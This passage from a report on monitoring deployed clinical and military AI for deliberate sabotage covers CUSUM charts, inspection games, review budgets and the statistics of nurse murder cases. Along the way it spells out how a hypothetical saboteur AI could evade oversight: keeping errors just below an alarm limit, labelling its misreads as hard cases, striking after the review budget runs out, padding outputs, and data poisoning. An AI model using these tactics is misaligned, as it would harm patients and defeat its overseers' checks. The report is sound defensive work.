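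The saving is similar for smaller changes. A sequential test with the same false positive rate and power as the 2,560-case review would need about 1,600 cases on average if the error rate had risen from 4 to 5 percent, and about 1,200 if it had not, though any one test could need more than 2,560.

### The CUSUM

Wald's test ends when the auditor clears the system, and the system could start sabotaging cases the next day. If the auditor ignored the lower limit and kept adding to the total, 1,000 honest cases would lower it to about −13. A system that then doubled its error rate could handle about 1,080 more cases, on average, before the total rose to 4.5.

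The CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents a system from building up credit in this way. It uses the same scores but never lets the total fall below zero. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, gives the rule as

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ)

where Xₜ is the total after case t and mₜ is that case's score. The auditor investigates when the total crosses the alarm limit.

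A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so the auditor chooses a limit based on the average number of honest cases between false alarms. By Wald's approximation, a limit of 4.5 gives one false alarm in about 6,400 honest cases, and a doubled error rate takes about 215 cases to detect. Raising the limit to 6.9 reduces false alarms to one in about 75,000 honest cases, while the number of cases needed to detect a doubling rises only to about 360.

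A chart designed to detect a doubling of the error rate is slow to detect a smaller rise. The table compares this chart with one designed to detect a rise to 5 percent. Both give one false alarm in about 75,000 cases.

| True error rate | Average cases until the 8 percent chart alarms | Average cases until the 5 percent chart alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (honest) | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 5,500 | 2,900 |
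| 8% | 360 | 530 |

If reviewers check 40 reports each working day, the 5 percent chart detects the smaller rise in about 73 working days, and each chart gives a false alarm about once every seven and a half years. The auditor can run both charts on the same reviews with almost no extra work.

The running total should stay hidden from the AI and its supplier. On the 8 percent chart, correct cases subtract more than errors add whenever the error rate is below 5.8 percent. A system with access to the total that could predict its own unintentional misses could hold its error rate just below that level and never set off the alarm. Across the scan reader's 73,000 reports a year, this would add about 1,300 missed findings. The same strategy would add about 350 on the 5 percent chart.

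The scores should also account for how hard each case is. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner et al., 2000) does this for heart surgery, using records in which 6.6 percent of patients died within 30 days. If a patient would have a probability p of dying under an honest surgeon, and the chart is designed to detect odds of death R times as high, a death gets a score of log(R/(1 − p + Rp)) and a survival gets log(1/(1 − p + Rp)).

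A rise from 4 to 8 percent multiplies the odds by 2.087. With R = 2.087 and p = 0.04, the formula gives the same 0.693 and −0.043 as before. For a scan that an honest reader would miss 30 percent of the time, a miss adds only 0.45 and a correct reading subtracts 0.28. The estimate of p has to come from information that the AI doesn't write, because a saboteur could otherwise make its errors count for less by describing the scans it misreads as difficult.

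A chart can't include a case until its ground truth arrives. If the hospital waits a year for biopsies, even the fastest chart will not alarm until more than a year after the sabotage begins, so the chart should use second readers' answers in the meantime.

### Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who killed patients for more than 20 years, often by injecting diamorphine, a medical form of heroin. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims, most of them older women. He certified the deaths as natural. Finding diamorphine in a body would have been strong evidence of murder, but the certificates gave nobody a reason to test for it.

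The number of deaths was far more revealing. In a 2001 report, Richard Baker compared the number of death certificates Shipman signed for people who died at home or in his practice with the number expected from other local doctors. Among patients aged 65 or over, Baker estimated 175 excess deaths of women and 49 of men by 1998. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, the inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group a year later.

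In 2003, Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a risk-adjusted sequential test to Shipman's record. Spiegelhalter and Best recount that the test could theoretically have detected him at the end of 1985, 13 years before police arrested him. He had killed 64 of his confirmed or probable victims by the end of 1985, and he went on to kill nearly 200 more. Detection was only theoretical because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors.

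*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) tested whether such monitoring would work with routine records. The researchers built CUSUM charts from annual deaths among the patients of 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages. The records contained little else about how ill the patients were, so the researchers widened the range that counted as normal.

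The wider range made Shipman look less unusual. Thomas reports in *Could maths have caught Shipman?* that Shipman had about ten excess deaths a year in the early 1990s, which put him only 1.7 standard deviations above the expected level. In 1998 he had nearly 40, which put him 6.6 standard deviations above it.

Aylin and colleagues estimated that a chart set to look for an excess of two standard deviations had a 97 percent chance of detection and a 5 percent false alarm rate. Thirty-three doctors, including Shipman, crossed that limit. With the chart set for four standard deviations, 12 did, again including Shipman. Investigators found that many of the other 11 doctors' patients had died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates.

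Eleven of the 12 alarms were false, although only 1.1 percent of the 1,008 other doctors triggered one. At that rate, the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would trigger about 300 false alarms over seven years. The two-standard-deviation chart would produce about 860.

According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later English inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital, the alarm for Shipman would have come about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. This is much later than 1985, partly because the routine records started only in 1993. The alarm would not by itself have shown that he was a murderer, according to the same evidence. Spiegelhalter and Best similarly recommend using the charts as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

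Baker could count the deaths because Shipman had falsified their causes but not their number. An auditor should likewise choose an outcome that the AI can't record or alter, such as the number of women who return with an advanced tumour within two years of a clear scan.

The comparison with other doctors is harder to apply to AI. Shipman's neighbours practised independently of him, but hospitals often use copies of the same AI model. If every copy misses the same extra cancers, no hospital's error rate will stand out.

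### False alarms in hospital monitoring

England also uses CUSUM charts to monitor deaths in its hospitals. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* estimates that random variation alone could have caused one alert in five. The relative risk of death fell by 38 percent in the month after an alert, but the study could not separate any benefit of the alert from chance, because an unusually bad run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. So an auditor who retrains an AI after an alarm should not treat the first drop in errors as proof that the retraining worked.

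*The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* describes a maternity unit's chart of newborns with low Apgar scores, which are quick ratings of a baby's condition after birth. The unit had 27 such babies in a year, ten more than expected from its baseline rate of 0.44 percent, and the chart gave several alarms. The study recommends checking the data for mistakes first, because an alarm shows that a recorded rate has changed but not why. If the chart tracked an AI system's errors, a new scanner or a software update could cause the same alarm as sabotage.

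### What hospitals and regulators monitor in 2026

American hospitals usually test AI tools before using them, but there is less evidence that they keep measuring errors afterwards. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews with 27 health-care leaders in May and June 2026. Ninety-two percent of the organisations that had deployed other companies' AI tools had evaluated them, but only 44 percent of the leaders had a dedicated testing environment. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a tool suited the staff's workflow, while others included tracking its accuracy over time.

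*New Healthcare AI "Operational Control-Plane" Benchmark Finds Governance Readiness Lagging* (2026), a survey by Black Book Research, found that 75 percent of respondents reported no routine monitoring of AI performance after deployment. 84 percent said that their organisations did not consistently record when staff overrode the AI, though these records would be an easy way to spot rising errors early. Black Book published the survey with an AI advisory firm, and both could profit from hospitals' concern, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

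In the United States, national monitoring is at an early stage. Marcus Schabacker, chief executive of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, said in November 2026 that ECRI had a contract from the FDA to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable.

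In August, ECRI (2026) also began accepting reports of errors by AI tools through its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has collected reports of faulty medical devices since 1972. Staff can report a wrong output even if someone caught it before it reached a patient. ECRI's experts investigate each report, share their findings with the person who sent it, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if they find a hazard. Schabacker said reports had begun to arrive by November.

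ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety or risk. In the past year, 31 percent had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 percent had not, and 35 percent were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey covers only what people noticed, so it can't establish a baseline error rate. The large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals couldn't establish one either.

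Voluntary reports have the same weakness. About half of patient safety events go unreported, according to government data cited in TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026). The reports also don't show how often each product was used, so they don't give an error rate. If reports about one product double, its error rate may have doubled, more hospitals may have bought it, or ECRI's campaign may have encouraged more staff to report problems.

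Reporting to ECRI should still help with odd failures. If ten hospitals each report one strange dose from the same product, ECRI can connect cases that each hospital would have dismissed. Reporting will help less against a system that misses a few extra faint tumours, because a radiologist who doesn't notice a miss can't report it.

### How long slow harm could go unnoticed

Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) estimates that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect it. In one scenario, an insider adds about 250 images to a million-image training set, and the model then misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Staff might attribute the pattern to known inequalities in care or to routine retraining.

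These delays are expert judgments about invented scenarios, and no hospital has supplied an observed delay. The paper also gives a range of 6 to 24 months for poisoned systems that pass standard validation. Its scenario estimates are shortest for an operating-room scheduler (3 to 6 months) and longest for a system that allocates donor organs (3 to 5 years), where patients are few and outcomes arrive late.

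The scan reader's 5 percent chart would detect a general rise to 5 percent in less than 6 months. But if the poisoning doubles the miss rate for only one twentieth of patients, the overall rate rises from 4 to 4.2 percent, which neither chart would detect quickly. A separate chart for that group would receive only two of the 40 daily reviews and take about 180 working days, or more than 8 months, to detect the doubling.

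Small errors can also grow when one system's output becomes another's input. *Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, simulated five linked AI tools in a primary-care clinic with 1,000 artificial patients. In one scenario, an attacker introduced errors of 1 percent over 100 feedback cycles. The total error reached 2.94 in the study's own units, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift. A single 10 percent error without feedback produced a total of 0.39.

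These figures don't show that small errors are inherently worse than large ones, because the slow attack had a feedback loop and 100 chances to do harm, while the single attack had neither. A feedback loop alone can greatly increase errors, even without an attacker. In the companion preprint, *Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), five tools without a loop produced almost exactly the sum of their separate errors. When referrals fed back into scheduling, the errors grew to 2.245 times that sum.

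Real records may be harder to monitor than simulated ones. A July 2026 follow-up, *The Ontological Attack Surface*, examined the coded diagnoses from 275 hospital admissions and reported a false positive rate of 25.8 percent that no scoring method could remove. At that rate, each flag would have a likelihood ratio below 4 even if the monitor flagged every tampered record.

A slow attack can also corrupt the baseline. Suppose a system's error rate starts at 4 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and the auditor compares each month with the average of the previous 12. The expected gap never exceeds 0.65 points, even after 40 months, when the error rate has doubled to 8 percent. The auditor should keep the original baseline unless independent evidence shows that the cases have become harder.

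### Monitoring in the armed forces

Wald's test needs an average of about 230 cases with known outcomes to detect a doubling of the error rate from 4 to 8 percent. If investigators had independently established the truth about 1 percent of the 13,000 American strikes on Iran, the auditor would have had 130 cases, and the campaign would probably have ended before the test detected a doubling. For missile warnings, there might not be 230 real cases in a century.

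Secrecy reduces the number further. One unit may know that a strike hit the wrong building, while the team that maintains the targeting software lacks permission to read the report. The military needs at least one auditor with access to both the AI's original output and the later finding. Outsiders can't check that auditor's figures unless the military releases them.

An opponent can also change the error rate. If enemy troops start putting decoy launchers in fields, a targeting system's error rate might rise from 4 to 8 percent without any sabotage. The auditor can give the same images to a different developer's system and chart the difference between the two error rates. If decoys fool both systems equally, the difference stays small. A large difference could still have an innocent cause, since one system may be worse at recognising decoys.

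Ground truth is often late, and sometimes it never arrives. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building contained. If a commander cancels an operation because of an AI's warning, nobody will learn for certain whether the attack it predicted would have happened. The outputs that an auditor can still score are those with a truth that someone can establish independently:

| AI output | How staff can establish the truth | Likely wait |
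|---|---|---|
| Spare-parts forecast | Count the parts that units actually requested | Weeks |
| Warning that an engine will fail | Have a mechanic inspect the engine | Days |
| Translation of an intercepted message | Have a second linguist translate the original | Days |
| Target nomination | Check a new image that the AI did not select | Hours or days |
| Forecast with a deadline | Record whether the event happened | Months |

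Spare-parts forecasts provide the most data. Suppose a saboteur lowers each one by a fifth of the usual forecasting error. If the errors were independent, Wald's test with the same 1 percent false positive rate and 90 percent power would need about 190 of the 2,000 forecasts the imaginary headquarters makes each day. But one offensive can raise demand for hundreds of parts at once, so the auditor should treat those forecasts as closer to one case than to hundreds.

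A sequential test could also catch the AI in the earlier example that reported a 70 percent chance for events that analysts put at 90 percent. Each event that happens adds log(0.9/0.7) = 0.25 to the total, and each that doesn't happen subtracts log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. If the analysts are right, the total rises by an average of 0.116 per forecast and reaches 4.5 after about 40 forecasts.

If each of these forecasts has a six-month deadline and ten come due each month, the alarm would come about ten months after the AI began shading its answers. It could take longer if many forecasts concerned the same war, because one surprise could decide several of them at once.

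## Dividing limited review effort between the two

Checking single acts, reviewing random samples and reading running charts all take the same experts' time. A pharmacist who spends a morning tracing one change to a dosing protocol can't spend it rereading doses. Hospitals had this problem before they used AI. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, report that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center opened electronic patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday. Software that looks for improper access raised more than 30,000 alerts a day, far more than the privacy officers could investigate.

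Yan and colleagues reject the obvious policy of investigating the most harmful kinds of violation first, because people who know the ranking can commit a slightly less harmful violation that nobody will investigate.

### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who can make only a limited number of checks and an inspectee who may break the rules and considers where the inspector is likely to look. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, is an early example. The inspector in Dresher's model could examine a fixed number of items or events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

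von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, solves a general version of Dresher's game. The inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods, and an inspection always catches a violation that happens in the same period. Suppose that the inspectee plans one violation and that getting caught ends the game without a further penalty. The inspector then does best by making every choice of m periods equally likely, and the violation escapes with probability 1 − m/n. With 5 inspections in 100 periods, it escapes 95 percent of the time.

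von Stengel also considers an inspector who announces the random rule and keeps to it. If getting caught is costly enough for both sides, the inspectee then obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. An auditor could likewise publish the share of outputs that reviewers check while keeping the selected cases secret. The auditor should also avoid running out of hours. If reviewers used up their monthly allowance by the 20th, a system that noticed could sabotage its work freely for the rest of the month.

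Deterrence works only on a system that has enough to lose. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models an inspectee that gains G from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one. The inspectee obeys the rules if the chance of detection is above G/(G + L). If the gain is nine times the loss, the inspector has to detect more than 90 percent of violations. Nobody knows G or L for an AI system, and a system willing to be shut down in exchange for a single catastrophe might be impossible to deter. Hospitals and armed forces should therefore choose checks for the harm they prevent rather than for their deterrent effect.

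### Equalising the harm that gets through

Suppose a hospital's AI produces 100 dose orders, 100 discharge summaries and 100 appointment letters a day. A sabotaged dose order would do 10 units of harm, a summary 4 and a letter 1. Reviewers can check 100 of the 300 outputs each day, and they always recognise sabotage in an output they check. The saboteur tampers with one output a day and knows how the reviewers divide their checks among the three types, but not which outputs they will check.

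| Division of the checks | Dose orders checked | Summaries checked | Letters checked | Saboteur's best target | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 33 | 33 | 33 | Dose order | 6.7 |
| Most harmful first | 100 | 0 | 0 | Summary | 4.0 |
| Equal harm left | 71 | 29 | 0 | Dose order or summary | 2.9 |

If h is the harm from one sabotaged output and p is the share of outputs checked, the expected harm that gets through is h(1 − p). The best division makes this figure equal for dose orders and summaries. Moving checks from one to the other would raise the figure for the type that lost them, and the saboteur would target that type. Letters get no checks because a sabotaged letter does less than 2.9 units of harm even when unchecked.

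Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, found the same pattern in a model that could describe a hospital auditing its employees. Under the auditor's best strategy, a violator expects the same gain from every audited target, and the auditor ignores any others.

Real reviewers miss some sabotage. If they catch a share c of the sabotaged outputs they check, the remaining harm becomes h(1 − cp). If they catch 80 percent, sabotaged dose orders would still cause 2 units of harm even if reviewers checked every order.

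Dresher also warned that the inspected side might tamper with the pool the inspector samples from. An AI could pad its output with hundreds of harmless summaries, so that 29 checks would cover a much smaller share of the important ones. The auditor can prevent this by checking a fixed share of each kind of output.

### Harm before a sampling alarm

Diffuse sabotage continues until reviewers have seen enough cases to raise an alarm. The extra errors in that time are

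extra errors per output × cases that must be reviewed ÷ share reviewed.

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 4 to 5 percent takes about 2,560 reviews. If reviewers check 5 percent of outputs, the system produces about 51,000 outputs before they finish, with about 510 extra misses. At 200 outputs a day, this takes more than eight months. The 2,560 reviews give 80 percent power, so one saboteur in five would still go undetected.

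Rearranging the formula shows that a hospital willing to tolerate at most 100 extra misses before an alarm has to review 0.01 × 2,560 ÷ 100, or about 26 percent, of reports. Even if it reviewed every report, about 26 extra misses would occur before the alarm, because the misses themselves are the evidence.

A smaller rise does more harm before it triggers an alarm. Detecting a rise from 4 to 4.5 percent takes about 9,900 reviews, so if the hospital reviews 5 percent of cases, the system would add about 990 misses before the alarm. But those misses would be spread over 2.7 years, and the harm per year would be half that of a one-point rise. The hospital therefore has to choose both the smallest rise it wants to detect and how long it can wait to detect it.

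### A budget for a radiology service

The two budgets below use invented workloads. Each assumes that the honest error rate is 4 percent and that the auditor knows it exactly.

| Each week | Radiology service | Intelligence cell |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 1,400 scan reports | 700 summaries |
| Expert hours available | 30 | 280 |
| Checks on single acts | 2 protocol changes, 6 hours | 28 proposed operations, 168 hours |
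| Random sampling | 210 scans, 21 hours | 98 summaries, 98 hours |
| Planted errors and other tests | 3 hours | 14 hours |
| Share of outputs sampled | 15% | 14% |
| Time to detect a rise from 4 to 5 percent | 12 weeks | 85 weeks |
| Extra errors by then | 170 | 590 |

In the radiology service, the single acts to review are protocol changes, such as a new standard dose of contrast dye, because one change affects many patients. An expert spends three hours reviewing each change. Radiologists spend six minutes rereading each sampled scan, without seeing the AI's report.

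Sampling 15 percent is ambitious for human peer review. Diagnostic Imaging quotes one radiologist whose practice tries to sample 1 to 2 percent of its volume and another whose practice reviews about 5 percent. At 5 percent, rereading would take this service only seven hours a week, but the expected harm before an alarm would triple.

The service can test the division by moving some hours. Suppose a sabotaged protocol would injure 500 patients before anyone noticed, and the expert's check catches 80 percent of such changes. The expected harm is then 100 injured patients, compared with 170 missed findings from diffuse sabotage. If the expert checked only one of the two changes, chosen at random, the service could reread 30 more scans and reduce the missed findings to about 150. But the expected harm from a sabotaged protocol would rise to 300 injured patients, and a saboteur would choose the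 protocol. The service should therefore keep checking both changes.

Any additional hours should go to rereading, where more harm still gets through. The service would need about 15 more hours a week to bring the missed findings down to 100 as well. This comparison counts a missed finding as equal to an injury from a bad protocol, but a hospital could reasonably weigh them differently.

### A budget for an intelligence cell

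The intelligence cell spends 60 percent of its time on proposed operations that are irreversible and rest on an AI summary. Analysts spend six hours on each, tracing the summary's main claims to their origins and looking for confirmation from a separate source. They also review randomly chosen summaries for an hour each.

Random sampling is much weaker here than in radiology because the reviewers make more mistakes. At the error rates assumed earlier for reviewers of summaries, detecting a rise from 4 to 5 percent takes about 8,300 reviews, or 85 weeks, while detecting a rise from 4 to 14 percent takes about 100. Sampling would therefore detect a gross decline in about a week, after some 70 extra bad summaries, but it might not detect a subtle one before the war ended.

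Moving all 168 hours to sampling would cut the 85 weeks to 31 but leave every proposed operation unchecked. The false report about the Chinese ship shows how much could depend on one of those checks. To find subtle distortion, the cell would do better to score the AI's forecasts and run paired tests, which take little of the analysts' time.

The budget also has to work in a crisis. If the number of proposed operations doubled, checking them would take 336 hours a week, more than the cell has. The commander could borrow analysts or postpone less urgent operations, but the cell should still continue a few random reviews so that a saboteur can't count on a period without them.

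### What fewer uses would change

Suppose the hospital group halves the scan reader's work from 200 reports a day to 100. A saboteur that adds one miss per 100 reports would then cause 365 extra misses a year instead of 730. If reviewers still reread ten reports a day, the share reviewed doubles from 5 to 10 percent. An alarm takes just as long because the number of daily reviews is unchanged, but the extra misses before it fall from about 510 to 260.

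Halving the uses does much less against a saboteur that needs only one success. Suppose officers can check 17 releases of force a day, chosen at random. By von Stengel's formula, a single false target goes unchecked 95 percent of the time if there are 340 releases that day and 90 percent if there are 170. The saboteur still has many chances and can wait for a good one. By contrast, if each release has the same small chance of causing an accidental catastrophe, halving the releases roughly halves that risk.

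Cutting the number of uses helps a lot if it lets officers check everything. If they had time for 170 checks a day and there were 340 releases, half of the false targets would go unchecked. If there were only 170 releases, officers could check them all, and the only false targets to get through would be those that the check itself missed.

The choice of which AI uses to remove can matter more than the number removed. If the hospital group stopped its AI from editing dosing protocols, it would lose only about 36 uses a year and would close off a way to harm thousands of patients. Stopping the AI from reading scans would remove 36,500 uses a year and leave that danger in place. It could also increase unintentional errors. If radiologists missed 6 percent of findings and the AI missed 4 percent, giving those scans to radiologists would add 730 misses a year, twice as many as the saboteur would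 have caused.

### If the system is not a strategic opponent

An inspection game assumes an opponent who plans around the inspector. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes such games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where there is no strategic adversary. If an AI system isn't trying to sabotage its users, its errors won't move to wherever reviewers have stopped looking. No present clinical or military system is known to have sabotaged its users of its own accord, so reviewing these systems may belong with quality control.

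Reviewers who expected only honest errors would divide their time differently. In the example with three kinds of output, suppose honest errors are equally common in each and do the same harm as sabotage. Reviewers would then prevent the most harm by checking all 100 dose orders. Checking 71 dose orders and 29 summaries to prepare for a saboteur would prevent 83 percent as much, a fairly modest reduction if sabotage is plausible at all.

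Much of the plan is also worth the effort because it catches honest mistakes. With an honest miss rate of 4 percent, the radiology service's 210 weekly rereads would include about eight missed findings. If the radiologists noticed them all, rereading would take about two and a half hours per patient they could call back. An expert who checks protocol changes would also catch typing errors. Tracing claims to their origins would have exposed the chatbot's guess about the ship earlier, and might have exposed the outdated label on the school in Minab.

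The case for checking every proposed operation depends more on how much harm a mistake would do. If an honest system supported one mistaken operation in 1,000, and the check always caught it, analysts would spend 6,000 hours, about three years of one person's work, to prevent each mistake. Most commanders would presumably accept that to avoid bombing a school, but not to avoid searching an empty warehouse.

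Choosing cases at random is harder to justify if honest error is the only concern. Itri and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, argue that random peer review is not designed to find diagnostic errors and that other methods could find far more of them. RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* reports that American radiology practices have broadly adopted peer learning, in which radiologists voluntarily submit cases that others could learn from. Radiologists may learn a great deal from these cases, but, like voluntary reports to ECRI, the cases can't provide an error rate.

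RADPEER, the peer-review programme of the American College of Radiology (ACR), takes less work than separate rereading. According to the ACR, a radiologist who is already comparing a new scan with an old one also scores the old report. But like the Canadian programme, RADPEER covers only patients who return and shows the reviewer the earlier reading.

A service that thinks sabotage very unlikely could give a third of its rereading time to cases that doctors have queried. It would probably find more honest mistakes. But the share of cases it rereads at random would fall from 15 to 10 percent, so a saboteur could cause about 260 extra misses before an alarm instead of 170.

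## Deciding whether a cluster of harms is more than chance

When a random sample or a running chart raises an alarm at one hospital, the auditor first has to decide whether chance could explain the harms. Some months will be worse than others even when the AI isn't sabotaging care, and an auditor who starts by asking why the AI harmed patients has already assumed that it did.

The best evidence on how people get this decision wrong comes from prosecutions of nurses. In most murder cases, the police know that somebody killed the victim. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a hospital has an unusual number of deaths, investigators may not know whether anyone was killed.

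### Lucia de Berk

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. The following year an appeal court convicted her of seven murders and three attempts. Her hospital had begun investigating after a child died suddenly in her care, and it then looked for other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts that seemed suspicious.

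The court consulted H. Elffers, a law psychologist, as its statistician. The table shows the data he used, as given in Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong's *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (2010). The last row follows from his method.

| | Juliana Children's Hospital | Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
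| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in her shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Chance of at least that many in her shifts | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 73 | 1 in 14 |

Elffers assumed that every shift had the same chance of an incident, whoever was working, and that incidents were independent. If 8 incidents fall at random among 1,029 shifts, the chance that all of them fall in the suspected nurse's 142 shifts is about 1 in 9 million. Suspicion could have fallen on any of the 27 nurses on that ward, so he multiplied the probability by 27 to get about 1 in 335,000. He then multiplied this by the probabilities for the other two wards and reached 1 in 342 million.

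That last multiplication was a mistake, because it makes anyone who works on several wards look guilty. A nurse with an average record, who has a 1 in 2 chance of doing at least that badly on each of ten wards, would get a combined probability of 1 in 1,024. Gill and colleagues pooled the three wards instead. With Elffers's data and assumptions, pooling gives about 1 in 3.8 million, before any correction for the number of nurses.

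Gill and colleagues also questioned whether all nurses have the same rate of incidents. An incident starts when a nurse decides to call a doctor, so a cautious nurse may record more of them. They let the rate vary between nurses according to an exponential distribution. At the average rate of 27 incidents in 1,734 shifts, the expected number in de Berk's 201 shifts is μ = 3.13, and the chance of k or more is (μ/(1 + μ))^k. For her 14 incidents, this is 1 in 49.

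That result depends on the generous assumption that nurses' incident rates follow an exponential distribution, which implies a two-thirds chance that one of two randomly chosen nurses has at least twice the rate of the other. The average also includes de Berk's own incidents, and with her colleagues' average alone the formula gives about 1 in 640. But nobody had measured how much nurses differ, so the figure of 1 in 3.8 million could not be justified either.

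The data were also unreliable. According to Gill and colleagues, investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts, relabelled others without clear reasons, and relied on the memories of people who knew what the investigators were looking for. Two years earlier, under a different name, the children's ward had had even more incidents than the number Elffers assumed was far higher than expected.

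The philosopher of science Ton Derksen revised the data, which left de Berk with 6 of 20 incidents. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) uses the revised data to calculate a probability of about 1 in 44 that an innocent nurse would have a record this bad. Multiplying by 27, the number of nurses, suggests there could be a 61 percent chance that at least one of them would have such a record if all were innocent. Gill and colleagues reject part of the revision because Derksen also removed incidents that the court had decided not to blame on de Berk. Green and colleagues say the probability for a single nurse may have been as high as 1 in 25.

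Better statistics alone were not enough to free de Berk, whom a court acquitted in 2010. The key, according to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021), was the collapse of the toxicological evidence in the case that triggered the investigation.

### The Royal Statistical Society's recommendations

Green and colleagues wrote their report for the Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians. It makes eight recommendations:

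- Investigators, prosecutors and defence lawyers should consult professional statisticians and call only qualified ones as expert witnesses.
- Experts should state how large an effect is as well as how improbable it would be by chance.
- They should explain what that probability means, and judges should consider instructing juries on it.
- A panel independent of both the suspect and the employer should guide the investigation.
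- Specialists such as pathologists and toxicologists should not know facts about the case that are irrelevant to their own question.
- Investigators should identify other possible causes and measure their effects before blaming anyone.
- A court that has to judge a flawed investigation should hear from independent statisticians and, where necessary, experts on bias.
- Legal and statistical organisations should train people together.

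For an AI system, the panel would have to be independent of the supplier as well as the hospital. A supplier would rather blame the hospital's staff, and a hospital that has cut its staff would rather blame the software.

### Lucy Letby

The English neonatal nurse Lucy Letby is serving 15 whole-life terms. Juries found that in 2015 and 2016 she murdered seven babies in her care at the Countess of Chester Hospital and tried to kill seven more. Part of the prosecution's case was that two abnormal blood tests were signs of insulin poisoning and that skin discolouration was a sign of injected air.

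The Week's *Lucy Letby and the importance of understanding statistics in the NHS* reports that prosecutors also used a chart of staff shifts to present Letby to the jury as the "one common denominator" in the deaths and collapses. Critics object that the jury did not hear about deaths when she was off duty, according to HeadTopics' *Questions Surrounding Lucy Letby Conviction And Evidence*, a news aggregator's summary. Leaving out such cases could make any nurse look guilty. If a unit had 60 collapses and a nurse worked a third of the shifts, about 20 would happen on her shifts by chance, and a chart of only those 20 would show her present every time.

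The prosecution gave the jury no figure like de Berk's 1 in 342 million, and the chart was only part of its case. The chart showed Letby present at every event, yet juries convicted her on only 15 of 22 charges, so they evidently did not treat her presence as sufficient proof. The prosecution's main medical expert, Dewi Evans, has also said that he picked out suspicious events from clinical notes without knowing who was on duty. These points make it less likely that juries convicted her on the chart alone, but they do not establish that the final list of events was complete or fairly chosen.

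The Royal Statistical Society has not taken a side. In the *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case*, it acknowledged concerns among its members and promised a meeting on how to put the 2022 recommendations into practice.

Letby's convictions still stood in late November 2026. The courts had twice refused her permission to appeal in 2024 (Henrys, 2026, *CPS decision not to charge Lucy Letby over six more babies upheld*). In February 2025, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, received a preliminary application from her. The commission can send a case back to the appeal court if there is a real possibility that the conviction will not be upheld, but it does not decide guilt (The Justice Gap, 2026, *CCRC publishes timeline for Letby application*).

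Lucy Letby's barrister says 26 experts have provided evidence that nobody murdered the babies. In January 2026 prosecutors decided not to charge her over nine other children because the evidence did not meet their test. The police had thought it did, as The Justice Gap's *CPS says no charges against Lucy Letby in relation to further allegations* reports.

CBS News' *Some of nurse Lucy Letby's baby killings could have been prevented* (2026) reported that a public inquiry in September blamed a "complete failure at all levels" to protect babies at the hospital. The inquiry's task was not to review Letby's convictions. On 20 November, IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Convictions Face Review Call After Expert Witness Disclosure Concerns* (2026) reported that her lawyers had asked for an urgent review, alleging that the defence was not told about concerns over a prosecution expert's clinical work.

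### Choosing the cases after seeing the suspect

According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*, several medical experts said they classed incidents as suspicious because de Berk was present. It was therefore circular to count those incidents as evidence that suspicious incidents happened when she was present.

Green and colleagues use an invented example to show how much experts' knowledge of a suspect can distort a count of suspicious deaths. Deaths on a ward rise from 100 in one year to 200 in the next for reasons unrelated to a newly hired nurse. If experts call 10 percent of deaths suspicious in both years, the count of suspicious deaths doubles from 10 to 20. But if they call 5 percent suspicious before she arrived and 15 percent afterwards, because they know about her, the count rises sixfold from 5 to 30.

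An auditor could make the same mistake by rereading every death at the hospital that raised the alarm and asking whether the AI might have contributed. The blind review used for routine samples prevents this if the auditor mixes in cases from other hospitals and leaves out the cases that caused the alarm.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

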